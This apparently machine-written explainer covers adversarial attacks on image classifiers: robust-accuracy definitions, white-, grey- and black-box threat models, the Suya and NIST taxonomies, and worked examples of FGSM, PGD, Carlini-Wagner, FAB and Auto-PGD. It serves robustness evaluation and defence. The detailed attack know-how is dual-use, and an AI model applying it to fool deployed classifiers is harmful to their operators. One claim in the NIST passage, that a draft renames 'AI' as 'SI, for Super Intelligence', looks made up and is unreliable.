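# White-box and black-box adversarial attacks: how the attack used changes the robustness that is measured

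## What robust accuracy measures

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model makes small changes to an input to make the model give a wrong answer. Researchers measure robustness by attacking a model on a test set and reporting how much of its accuracy remains. They classify attacks by what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker has the model, including its weights. A black-box attacker can only send the model inputs and read its answers, or must develop the attack on a different model. The same classifier can appear much more robust under one kind of attack than under the other, so a robustness figure means little unless the reader knows which attack produced it and how well it was run. Most measurements come from image classifiers, for which researchers commonly use the same datasets and the same limits on how much an input may be changed.

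### A classifier and a small change

An image classifier takes in the colour values of an image's pixels and returns a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce the average of a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the correct class y of an input x scores poorly against the other classes. An attacker makes this loss large by changing x while leaving θ fixed.

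In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) tested GoogLeNet, an image classifier of the time, on one altered photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They shifted every value in the picture by 0.007 on the network's own scale, up or down, whichever raised the loss. This shift corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The change was too small to see, but GoogLeNet put the picture in a different class.

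Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small perturbations can fool a model because many tiny changes add up. Take a model that multiplies each of n input values by a weight and sums the results, and let m be the average size of a weight. An attacker who moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n, so it can be large for an image with thousands of values even when ε is small. When they attacked a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s this way, letting each pixel move by a quarter of its range, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

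The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and it needs a norm, a rule for measuring the size of the perturbation δ. Two are standard:

- L-infinity: ‖δ‖∞ = the largest |δⱼ| over all values j
- L2: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), the Euclidean length

An 8-bit image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Software usually rescales these to run from 0 to 1, which makes one step equal to 1/255. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to eight steps in either direction, so a red value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. Some papers drop the denominator and write ε = 8.

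An L2 budget limits the overall length of the perturbation, so the attacker can spread the change across many values or concentrate it in a few. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and so 3,072 values. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can move one value by half its range, or all of them by a little over two steps of 1/255 each. The one-value change is about 16 times the 8/255 limit, while a perturbation that uses all eight steps everywhere has an L2 length of about 1.74. Each budget therefore allows perturbations that the other forbids, and robustness figures under the two norms measure resistance to different sets of perturbations.

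Most published work uses the budgets that *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set for its public leaderboard: 8/255 or an L2 length of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, and 4/255 on ImageNet. These budgets are meant to be small enough that the image's true class stays the same. Much larger budgets make the test pointless. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that an attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can turn any image into the same flat grey, so no classifier can do better than guess. The budget is one part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change.

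### Three rates

Suppose a test set has N inputs xᵢ with correct classes yᵢ. Let f(x) be the class the model predicts for x, and let A(x) be the perturbed input that an attack A returns for x.

- Clean accuracy = the share of i for which f(xᵢ) = yᵢ
- Robust accuracy = the share of i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- Attack success rate = (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f(A(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ) ÷ (number of i with f(xᵢ) = yᵢ)

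Leaving the input unchanged is an allowed perturbation, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. The denominators differ, as Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, spell out: robust accuracy is a share of the full test set, the success rate a share of the inputs that the model got right to begin with. If one counts as robust the inputs that stayed correct under the attack, the conversion is

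attack success rate = 1 − robust accuracy ÷ clean accuracy

A model with 80% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images classifies 800 correctly before the attack and 500 after it. The attack has flipped 300 of the 800 correct predictions, a success rate of 37.5%.

Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether a successful attack requires the model to have classified the original input correctly. If the 200 images the model misclassified before the attack count as successes, the success rate for the same model and attack is 500 in 1,000, or 50%. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) defines success as any change in the predicted class, whether or not the original prediction was correct. Under that rule, the rate is between 30% and 50%, depending on how many of the 200 wrong predictions the attack changes. Calculating robust accuracy from a success rate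 therefore requires the clean accuracy and the counting rule. When only correctly classified images are counted, a success rate of 37.5% means 50% robust accuracy for the model above and about 59% for one with 95% clean accuracy.

Robust accuracy takes the worst case over perturbations but averages over inputs, and the average can hide inputs that are much easier to attack. Jung and Szyller planted mislabelled images in the training data of a CIFAR-10 model, choosing images that they expected to lie near a boundary between classes. They then attacked the images whose false label the model had learned, trying to bring back the original label. This worked for 91% of them at 8/255, while an ordinary attack on the same model succeeded 37% of the time. Because they chose and mislabelled these images to be fragile, the 91% does not estimate the success rate on ordinary images.

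### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Clean accuracy is easy to measure by running the model on the test set and counting the correct predictions. Robust accuracy is harder to measure because an image counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every allowed perturbation δ. For one CIFAR-10 image with a perturbation limit of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values can take up to 17 settings. That allows up to 17^3,072 images, a number with about 3,780 digits, which is too many to test. Random sampling doesn't help much either, because an attacker needs only one failure and sampling is unlikely to find rare ones. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

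A cleverer method would use the structure of the network, but this can also require too many checks. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Once every unit is fixed in one of these two states, the network is linear and easy to check, but n units can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of states. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P equals NP.

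For small networks, exact robust accuracy can sometimes be computed, which gives a rare chance to check an attack's accuracy estimate. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, expressed the calculation as an optimisation problem in which some variables can only be 0 or 1, and solved it for every test image in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They compared the result with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box attack that increases the loss in small steps. The figures below, converted from error rates to accuracies, are for one small convolutional architecture, trained separately for each L-infinity budget.

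| Budget (pixel scale 0 to 1) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy according to PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% |

At the smallest budget PGD was nearly right. At the largest it overstated robust accuracy by almost ten percentage points: for about one test image in ten, a successful perturbation existed within the budget and PGD missed it. These are tiny networks and one attack with one set of settings, so the size of the gap does not carry over to other models. The direction does. When an attack succeeds, the perturbed image is itself the proof that the model is not robust on that input. When an attack fails, the search has come up empty, and a better search might not. Every input that is truly robust survives every attack, but some survivors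 are merely inputs on which the attack gave up. Hence

robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack A, for any attack A within the budget.

How close measured robust accuracy is to the true value depends on the attack. Croce and colleagues warn that a poor choice of step size or too few iterations can make a model appear more robust than it is. Running several attacks and counting an input as robust only if it withstands all of them lowers the measured value, but never below the true one. For large networks, the remaining gap is unknown. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, still describe verification as an open problem, and their scoring rules include a category for runs that end in neither a proof nor a counterexample.

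A certificate is a proof that no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer on a given input. The share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certificate is a lower bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues leave such bounds off their leaderboard because they are often well below the true value, especially when the model was not trained with certification in mind.

### Access to the model

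Robust accuracy is defined independently of what the attacker knows. A perturbation within the budget either fools the model or does not, however it was found. The attacker's knowledge affects the measurement because it determines which methods can be used to search for these perturbations. An attacker with white-box access can compute, for every pixel, which direction raises the loss and how steeply. With only black-box access, the attacker has to infer this from the model's outputs or compute it on a substitute model, in which case the result may not carry over. There are also levels of access between these two.

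This implies, without any experiment, that the best white-box attack does at least as much damage as the best black-box attack at the same budget and with the same computing power. An attacker who holds the weights can run the model on their own machine, and so can simulate every query that a black-box attacker might send. They can also build the same substitute model from the same materials. Every black-box attack is therefore available to the white-box attacker, who also has other options. Carlini and colleagues describe white-box attacks as "a strict super-set of black-box attacks".

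Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, placed black-box and white-box attacks at opposite ends of a single scale, the number of queries the attacker may make. A black-box attacker with unlimited queries can learn the model's answer to every input, which makes it equivalent to a white-box attacker. They asked how many queries an attacker needs to cause a fixed fraction (half, in their main definition) of the largest error that an attacker with full knowledge and unlimited computing power could cause. For a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point, they proved on a two-dimensional toy problem that this number grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set. Keeping the weights secret can therefore force an attacker to make many queries, but the perturbations that would fool the model still exist.

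The ordering holds for the best possible attacks, but not necessarily for two attacks that somebody actually ran. Suppose a model's true robust accuracy is 50%, but its measured accuracy is 58% under a hastily run white-box attack and 55% under a black-box attack with many queries. Both figures are valid upper bounds on the true value, and the lower one is more informative. This result is consistent with the ordering, since a white-box attacker could have run the same black-box attack and also reached 55%. It shows that the white-box attack was weaker than it could have been, often because the model's gradients were misleading.

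### Training against an attack

Attacks are also the raw material of the most widely used defence. Adversarial training generates perturbed inputs as training goes along and teaches the model to classify them correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

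Here E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's search for the allowed perturbation with the highest loss, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs that the search finds. Since the exact inner maximum is usually infeasible to compute, they used seven steps of PGD on CIFAR-10. The model therefore learns to resist the perturbations that PGD finds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) notes that the loss minimised this way is only a lower bound on the true worst case. The resulting network kept 45.8% accuracy at 8/255 under a 20-step version of the same attack. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), the best figure on CIFAR-10 by October 2026 was 74%, for a model trained on 300 million generated images. Both figures were measured with attacks, and neither is certified.

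## How attacks are classified by what the attacker knows

An attacker may have a model's weights or may be unable to send it any images. Most attacks assume something in between, and two attacks labeled "black-box" can make very different assumptions.

### What an attacker can have

Knowing the weights helps an attacker most. An attacker who knows only the architecture (the arrangement of the network's layers) can still train a surrogate model with the same design, but its weights will differ from the target's because training starts from random values. Knowing the training data also helps. A surrogate trained on the same images tends to have similar boundaries between classes, so a perturbation that fools it is more likely to fool the target too.

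An attacker who can send inputs to the target also learns from its outputs. Suppose an animal classifier gives a photograph 62% for cat, 30% for dog and 8% for fox, and a small change to the picture moves these scores to 58%, 34% and 8%. An attacker who sees the scores learns that the change helped, while one who sees only the predicted class gets "cat" both times and learns very little until the predicted class changes. Many commercial services fall between these cases, returning scores for only a few of the most likely classes.

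Some attackers cannot query the model before they attack. *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks on image classifiers by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a malware author who wants to get past a victim's detection system but cannot test the malware against it first. At the other extreme, an attacker may have the model on their own hardware, encrypted in a secure enclave, where they can query it without limit but cannot see its weights.

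These levels of access do not form a single scale. An attacker with the training data but no queries and an attacker with ten thousand queries but no data each have something the other lacks. Głuch and Urbanke's proposed scale counts only queries, so it leaves out such differences.

### Four axes for black-box attacks

Suya and colleagues collected 164 attacks from the years 2014 to 2023 and sorted them by what each one assumes. Their taxonomy has four axes:

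- Interactive queries: the attacker either can or cannot query the target and learn from its answers before submitting the final input.
- Feedback: each answer contains only the predicted label, the scores of the k highest-ranked classes (top-k), or the scores of all classes.
- Quality of auxiliary data: the attacker's own data has no overlap, partial overlap or complete overlap with the target's training data.
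- Quantity of auxiliary data: the attacker has enough data to train a useful model, or too little.

Auxiliary data is whatever data the attacker holds at the start. Overlap refers to how well the kinds of images and labels in it match those in the target's training set, so overlap can be complete even if the attacker has none of the actual training images. The threshold for enough data is vague, and Suya and colleagues let it depend on the application. For instance, one could require enough data to train a surrogate whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the target's.

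Pretrained models complicate the scheme because someone who downloads a model trained on ImageNet benefits from that dataset without having any of its images. Suya and colleagues classify such an attacker as having no data of their own, and judge quality by the data used to train the downloaded model. Under this rule, five published attacks fall into five different cells of the taxonomy, all in the half where the attacker starts with too little data to train a model.

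| Attack | Interactive queries | Feedback | Auxiliary data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | No | None | Pretrained surrogate, complete overlap |
| SignFlip | Yes | Label only | None |
| NES (top-k version) | Yes | Top-k scores | None |
| Square Attack | Yes | All scores | None |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | All scores | Pretrained surrogates, complete overlap |

The taxonomy has 24 cells, and Suya and colleagues found no attack for 12 of them. The empty cells include every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that resembles the target's only partly or not at all. They consider this perhaps the most relevant situation in practice, since anyone can gather roughly similar pictures from the internet but few people can sample from a company's private training data. They also found only one attack designed for top-k scores, which many commercial services return. Published black-box results therefore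 do not cover some of the most likely attackers.

Suya and colleagues tested targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong class (an untargeted attack may produce any). Each attack could make up to 100,000 queries, and the model returned only its top class and that class's score. Their adaptation of the Square Attack clearly beat NES as the number of queries grew, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, did better than the adaptation at most query counts. Extra information should never hurt an attacker, who can always ignore it. SignFlip probably won because researchers had worked much harder on label-only attacks than on top-k attacks. Scores do help when an attack uses them well. At 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with all the scores almost always succeeded.

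### A claim that did not survive equal access

ODS-RGF estimates the target's gradient from queries and uses surrogate models to choose which directions to try. Tashiro and colleagues, who developed it, found that it needed fewer queries than the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues repeated the comparison in the same set-up, but gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. They first computed perturbations on the surrogates and tried them on the target, then ran the Square Attack only on the images where these perturbations failed. They called the combination Hybrid-Square.

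The plain Square Attack succeeded on every image, with an average of 2,317 queries. ODS-RGF succeeded on 97.7% of images, with an average of 1,242 queries. Hybrid-Square succeeded on every image, with an average of 117 queries.

ODS-RGF does use fewer queries than the plain Square Attack, as originally measured, but the claim that it is the better attack for someone who has surrogates no longer holds. Suya and colleagues took the idea for the stronger baseline from work that appeared before ODS-RGF. They call their experiment preliminary, and it covers only one set-up, but tuning is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

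The same mistake can make a defence look stronger than it is. For example, a developer might test a model against ODS-RGF with a limit of 500 queries per image and find that the attack fails on most images. The developer might then conclude that the model resists attackers who have surrogate models, even though Hybrid-Square would have broken it well within that limit.

### Goals, capabilities and knowledge

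The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a broader taxonomy that also covers attacks on training and on privacy. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive models, such as image classifiers, by the stage of learning at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

One taxonomy of attacks distinguishes three goals: disrupting a service (availability), making the model give wrong answers (integrity), and extracting information about the model or its training data (privacy). It also lists six capabilities: control of training data, of the model's parameters, of test inputs and of source code, the ability to submit queries, and a "label limit". The label limit is a restriction on attackers who can insert training samples but cannot choose their labels.

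In these terms, an adversarial perturbation is an integrity attack on a deployed model by someone who controls test inputs. Vassilev and colleagues call this evasion, and they list black-box evasion, which relies on query access, as a separate class. Their scheme separates evasion from backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds it to a test input. It also separates what attackers can change from what they can see. An attacker who can read the weights but not alter them has no control of the model but has the knowledge needed for the strongest evasion attacks.

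For knowledge, Vassilev and colleagues use three labels:

- White-box: full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the architecture and the hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). The definition also takes in attackers who know which defences are in place.
- Black-box: minimal knowledge or none. The attacker may have query access but knows nothing else about how the developers trained the model.
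- Grey-box: anything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the parameters, or the parameters but not the training data.

Black-box attacks have been described as the most practical, because the attacker needs only the interface that ordinary users have. White-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and the main reason to study them is to test a system against the worst case.

NIST revises this taxonomy regularly. The 2025 edition updated and restructured the part on generative AI from the January 2024 version. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft of the next edition, with comments open until 18 December 2026. The draft is numbered SP 2400-102 instead of continuing the AI 100-2 series, and it shifts the emphasis to agentic systems, meaning AI systems that take actions such as browsing the web or running commands on a computer. The 2025 edition covered the security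 of agents in less than a page. NIST (2026) also announced a separate index of attacks on such systems, to accompany the general one. The draft replaces "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence". The abstract of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which has four co-authors from the 2025 edition, still classifies attacks by the attacker's "goals, objectives, capabilities, and knowledge", so the basic dimensions have not changed.

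### One label, several meanings

Suppose an attacker trains a surrogate model on ImageNet, computes a perturbation on it, and uses that perturbation against a target model that someone else trained on ImageNet. Suya and colleagues classify this as a black-box attack because the attacker has no access to the target's internals. Vassilev and colleagues' definitions make it a grey-box attack because the attacker has data distributed like the training data. Under their definitions, an attacker who has the weights but not the training data is also grey-box, whereas most robustness papers would call that attacker white-box.

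The disagreement over what to call an attack that has the weights does little harm, because projected gradient descent doesn't use the training data and so gives the same figure under either name. The disagreement over transfer attacks matters more. Suya and colleagues point to evidence that their success can drop significantly when the surrogate's training data doesn't closely match the target's. A model may therefore appear much less robust to a "black-box" attack when the two training sets overlap completely than when they don't.

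Defining black-box attacks by missing access also includes attacks that barely search. Gaussian noise, salt-and-pepper noise (which turns random pixels black or white) and random colour changes require no information from the model, so they meet the definition. But they only sample at random, and a model that withstands them may still fail against an attack that uses its outputs. If the colour changes have no size limit, they also ignore the perturbation budget, so accuracy under them could be higher or lower than the robust accuracy at 8/255.

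A "black-box accuracy of 70%" reported without further detail could thus come from random noise, from a transfer attack with a poorly matched surrogate, or from a score-based attack with thousands of queries per image. Results can differ even under the same threat model. Suya and colleagues tested a transfer attack called MIDI-FGSM in a targeted setting, where the convention was to stop after 40 iterations. Letting it run long enough raised its success rate from below 20% to nearly 80%. The attacker knew no more about the target than before and had only used more computation on the surrogate. The perturbation budget can matter as much. Transfer attacks that nearly always succeed on standard models at 16/255 can drop below 60% at 8/255.

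### Two meanings of a "known" attack

The words "known" and "unknown" cause a similar confusion because they can describe what either side knows. The attacker may know the model, which makes the attack white-box. Independently, the defender may know the attack from having trained the model to resist it.

Mądry and colleagues trained a network on perturbations from projected gradient descent, then tested it with a longer run of the same attack. The attacker had the network's weights, and the defender had trained the network against the attack method. If an attacker with the same weights switches to L2 perturbations, and the network was trained only on L-infinity ones, the attacker still knows the model but the defender has not prepared for the attack. If the attacker instead runs projected gradient descent on a surrogate model and transfers the result to the target, the defender has prepared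 for the method, but the attacker has never seen the target's weights. In a label-only query attack on the same network, the attacker would not have the weights and the defender would not have prepared for the method.

The two meanings also have opposite effects on measured accuracy. Accuracy tends to be higher when the attacker does not know the model, because such an attacker usually does less damage, and lower when the defender did not train against the attack, because such an attack often does more. A paper that reports good accuracy on "unknown attacks" needs to specify whether the attacker did not know the model or the defender did not train against the attack.

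An evaluator can have access to every weight and still run a standard attack with default settings, so a white-box attack may not be adapted to the defence.

### What each access level requires in a report

Every robustness figure needs to be reported with the norm, the perturbation budget, the attacker's aim (targeted or untargeted) and the rule for counting successes. The other details to report depend on what access the attack had to the model.

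| Access to the target | Typical attack | What must also be reported |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Projected gradient descent | Number and size of steps, number of restarts, whether the attack was adapted to the defence |
| Architecture or training data, but no weights | Transfer from a surrogate of the same design or trained on the same data | What the surrogate shares with the target, number of iterations or running time |
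| Queries that return all scores | Square Attack | Query limit, average number of queries, any surrogates used |
| Queries that return top-k scores | NES (top-k version) | The value of k, query limit, result of a label-only attack for comparison |
| Queries that return only the label | SignFlip | Query limit, choice of starting image |
| No queries | MI-FGSM on a pretrained surrogate | Surrogate models, overlap of their training data with the target's, number of iterations or running time |

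## How white-box attacks use gradients

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), gives the slope of the loss for each input value. A single backward pass through the network computes all 3,072 slopes for a CIFAR-10 image. White-box attacks differ in how they turn these slopes into a perturbation, how often they recompute them, and which loss they use.

### One step: FGSM

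The attack that Goodfellow and colleagues ran on GoogLeNet is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Its formula is

x_adv = clip(x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)))

The sign function replaces each entry of the gradient with +1, −1 or 0, and clipping keeps the perturbed input within the valid range of 0 to 1.

Take a linear classifier with three input values and the score s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + x₃ − 0.5. It predicts class A when s is positive and class B otherwise, and its probability for A is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). The input (0.6, 0.3, 0.4) belongs to class A. Its score is 0.2, so p is 0.55 and the loss, −log p, is 0.60. The gradient of this loss is −(1 − p) times the weights:

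−0.45 × (2, −3, 1) = (−0.90, 1.35, −0.45)

The signs of the gradient are (−1, +1, −1), so FGSM with ε = 0.05 moves the input to (0.55, 0.35, 0.35). The score falls to −0.1, the loss rises to 0.74, and the classifier now predicts B.

*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses FGSM and two other one-step attacks. The other two rescale the whole gradient, one by its largest entry and the other by its Euclidean length, so the entries keep their relative sizes. The three attacks give different steps on the example above with ε = 0.05.

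| Step | Change in score | New score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of the gradient (FGSM) | −0.300 | −0.100 | B |
| Gradient divided by its largest entry | −0.233 | −0.033 | B |
| Gradient divided by its L2 length | −0.187 | +0.013 | A |

For a linear model, no L-infinity perturbation of the same size can lower the score further than FGSM does. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so a direction that raises the loss at the original image may stop raising it partway through the step. FGSM is therefore a weak test, and *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) treats it as a lower bound on attack strength.

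FGSM's advantage is speed, and *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) reduces its computation further by skipping the backward pass and predicting the gradient from the network's internal activations with a linear formula. The attack therefore follows an estimate of the gradient instead of the gradient itself.

### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

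x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = P(x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)))

Here α is the step size and P is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest allowed point. Under an L-infinity budget, P clips each value. Suppose a pixel's red value starts at 120, with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255. Four upward steps take it to 128. A fifth would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. If the gradient has changed sign by then, the value moves down to 126 instead. FGSM cannot make this correction because it takes only one step.

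Under an L2 budget of ε, the attack steps along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length. If the total perturbation δ becomes longer than ε, the projection multiplies all of it by ε/‖δ‖₂.

PGD often starts from a random point within the budget, and an evaluator can run it several times from different points. Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD with restarts comes close to the strongest attack that uses only gradients. How close it comes depends on the loss and the step size.

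### The Carlini-Wagner loss

The usual loss is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The softmax function computes the probabilities from the logits z: pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ e^(zⱼ). Raising this loss makes the correct class less probable, but the model errs only if another class becomes more probable. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two perturbed versions of the same CIFAR-10 image.

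| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct class | 30.25% | 34.74% |
| Probability of the likeliest wrong class | 20.24% | 57.45% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.196 | 1.057 |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | −0.402 | +0.503 |
| Attack | Fails | Succeeds |

The first version has the higher cross-entropy loss, but the model classifies it correctly because the remaining probability is spread over nine wrong classes. An attack that only maximises cross-entropy would select this version over the second, which the model misclassifies.

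The Carlini-Wagner (CW) loss avoids this problem by comparing the correct class directly with its strongest rival:

CW = (largest zᵢ among the wrong classes) − z_y

The margin loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong. Carlini and Wagner introduced it in 2017 as part of an attack that jointly minimised the perturbation size and a margin of this kind. Many later papers use the loss inside PGD, with a fixed budget, and still call the resulting attack "C&W", so readers can't tell from the name alone which attack was used.

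Each loss works on some images where the other fails. Liu and colleagues ran PGD and a budget-limited C&W attack for 500 iterations each on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. Both attacks succeeded on 54.71% of the images, only PGD on a further 1.84%, and only C&W on another 1.57%. Running both therefore raises the success rate from PGD's 56.55% to 58.12%.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

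FGSM and PGD try to maximize the loss within a fixed budget, whereas a minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest δ that changes the prediction. In the three-value example, a minimum-norm attack would find that an L-infinity perturbation just over 0.2/6 ≈ 0.033 is enough, while FGSM at 0.05 shows only that 0.05 is enough.

At each iteration, the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) uses the gradients of the logits to approximate the boundary between two classes as flat, then moves towards that boundary while trying to keep the perturbation short. The untargeted version needs gradients for every class, which takes too much computation on ImageNet, where there are a thousand classes. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore uses a version that considers one target class at a time. It also leaves FAB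 out when testing randomized classifiers, because FAB stops on or very near the boundary, where a small random change in the classifier can undo the attack's success.

A fixed-budget attack gives a model's accuracy at that budget, while a minimum-norm attack gives a distance for each image, the size of the smallest successful perturbation it finds. Average distance can rank models differently from robust accuracy. Suppose the smallest successful perturbations for four images are 2/255, 2/255, 20/255 and 20/255 on one model, and 9/255 for all four on another. The first model has the larger average distance, 11/255 against 9/255, but at a budget of 8/255 its robust accuracy is 50%, while the second model's is 100%.

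To compare a minimum-norm attack fairly with a fixed-budget attack such as PGD, an evaluator can count the images whose distance exceeds the chosen budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) repeats this count for every budget to plot robust accuracy against perturbation size. Each distance is an upper bound on the true smallest one, so the curve is also an upper bound. PGD accuracy at 8/255 cannot be converted back into distances, because it does not show how far any image is from the boundary. The success rate of a minimum-norm attack with no size limit is also uninformative, because almost any image can be misclassified if the change is large enough.

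### What makes one run stronger than another

Two evaluators can both report "PGD at 8/255" and get different accuracies from the same model, partly because they used different step sizes. Steps that are too large jump past good perturbations, while very small ones may not get far enough before the run ends. Croce and Hein tried fixed steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε on dozens of published models and found that the best choice varied between models.

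More iterations help only while the search is still improving. In Croce and Hein's tests, the loss usually levelled off after a few iterations, so a run of 1,000 steps could be little stronger than a much shorter one. Cutting iterations can still matter, however. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reduced the standard 100 iterations to 40 and left out FAB to save computation, and its accuracies were about 0.5 percentage points higher than those on the RobustBench leaderboard. Though small, this error is as large as the difference between some neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

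Restarts help when an attack gets stuck from its first starting point, but they can take a lot of computation. For one CIFAR-10 model, the developers measured 52.81% robust accuracy with a PGD variant that used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 36,000 gradient steps per image. AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's fixed set of four attacks, gave 52.84% with far less computation.

An evaluator can also run the attack separately against several wrong classes and count an image as robust only if every run fails. This keeps the search from being limited to the wrong class that looks best at the start. Croce and Hein compared an untargeted attack with five restarts to a targeted version that tried the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. The targeted version gave lower accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and ImageNet. For one model, measured accuracy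 fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. Part of the advantage may come from extra computation, since nine runs use more steps than five. On MNIST, the untargeted version was usually stronger.

### Auto-PGD

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein developed, chooses the step size automatically. It starts with a step of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole allowed range, and carries over part of the previous movement as momentum. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if either of two conditions holds:

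- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size did not change at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far has not improved since then.

After halving the step size, the attack restarts from the best point it has found. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If 14 of the 19 iterations between the first two checkpoints raise the loss, the share is 73.7% and the attack halves the step size. If 15 do, the first condition for halving is not met.

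APGD explores widely at first and searches more finely later. In a longer run, the checkpoints are further apart and the exploration lasts longer. The evaluator only has to choose the number of iterations. With cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions of PGD on 32 of 43 models. Most of the exceptions were models with misleading gradients, where the extreme step size of 2ε worked best because it made PGD behave more like a random search.

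### When the gradient rounds to zero

Automatic step sizes do not help if the computed gradient is zero. This can happen with cross-entropy when a model is very confident. The gradient is

∇ₓCE = (p_y − 1)∇ₓz_y + Σ pᵢ∇ₓzᵢ, with the sum over the wrong classes.

Suppose a model has three classes with logits 110, 0 and −10, and the first class is correct. To compute the softmax, software subtracts the largest logit from all three and takes exponentials, which gives 1, e⁻¹¹⁰ and e⁻¹²⁰. The second number is about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁸. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so both small terms become zero, which is called underflow. The probabilities are then 1, 0 and 0, every term of the gradient is zero, and PGD does not move the input from its starting point.

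Dividing all the logits by 10 gives 11, 0 and −1. This preserves the order of the logits, so the prediction does not change for any input. But e⁻¹¹ is about 0.000017, which 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so the gradient is small but no longer zero. PGD uses only the gradient's sign, so the attack can take full-sized steps again.

Rounding can distort the gradient well before it vanishes. Once the gap between the top two logits exceeds about 17, p_y rounds to exactly 1, and the term that lowers the correct class's logit disappears. The attack can still raise the other classes' logits, but it no longer follows the true gradient.

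Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss avoids the problem:

DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) ÷ (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the logits 110, 0 and −10, the loss is −110/120, or about −0.917. Dividing every logit by 10 gives −11/12, which is the same value. Adding a constant to every logit doesn't change the loss either. The CW loss also avoids this underflow because it uses no exponentials, but it depends on the scale of the logits, so a sufficiently extreme rescaling could still make its gradient vanish.

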